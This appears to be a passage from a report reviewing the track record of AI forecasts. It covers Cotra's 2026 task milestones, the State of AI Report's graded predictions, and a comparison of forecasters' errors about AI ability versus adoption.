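Cotra also chose two tasks in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier one by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. The table gives the results from an August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

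| Field | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match top players at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Planning | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
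| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. A rough check supports the lower end of that range. If the probabilities were right, AI should complete about 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 tasks by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if the completions are spread evenly. It had completed about four, a third more than expected. But a difference of one task could easily be chance, and two of the four were judgment calls. Cotra also left much of the grading to two AI models, which graded the birthday party differently.

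Scoring the paper was a judgment call because AI had found publishable mathematics but might not have been able to explain it well enough for a journal. Results in the following months removed any doubt about the mathematics, but not about whether AI could write it up well enough.

Cotra also noted that the tasks may favour AI, because tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. Planning a wedding, which mostly involves dealing with other people, was the task furthest from completion.

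### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report (2026) has the longest continuous record. Since 2018, this annual review of the field has ended with a short list of predictions for the next 12 months. It has graded 69 of these predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The predictions made in 2025 did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

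These percentages can't show whether the authors were overconfident, because the predictions came without probabilities. A 48% success rate would suggest good calibration if they considered each prediction 50% likely, but overconfidence if they considered each one 80% likely. The authors also grade their own predictions, though they publish a reason for each verdict so that readers can dispute it.

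The record is more useful for comparing subjects. With half credit for partial hits, the predictions made from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on products, adoption and company behaviour, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics, although the last two had only four predictions each. Many of the missed predictions came true later. For example, a 2018 prediction that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year came true in about 2022.

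### Errors about ability and errors about effects

Forecasters who overestimated what AI could do often underestimated how quickly people would use it, and the reverse also happened.

| Forecaster | What AI could do | Adoption and effects |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | About right, or slightly too slow | Too much propaganda and too many new chip factories |
| *AI 2027* | Too fast on 2025 coding tests | Too little revenue, too much public attention and government action |
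| Musk, Amodei and Altman | Too fast on general ability | Too fast outside programming |
| Marcus | Too slow on mathematics, right about unreliable agents | Few precise predictions |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Too fast on most tests | Much too little revenue |
| Cotra, for 2026 | Too slow on software and mathematics | Too little revenue |

Forecasters made opposite errors about two kinds of adoption. They consistently underestimated revenue, which grows when individual customers decide to pay for a product. But they were too early in predicting developments that require large organisations to act, such as hospitals changing how they employ radiologists, China's government merging AI projects and manufacturers opening chip factories. Moving every economic forecast in the same direction to correct for past errors would therefore make forecasts of one kind worse.
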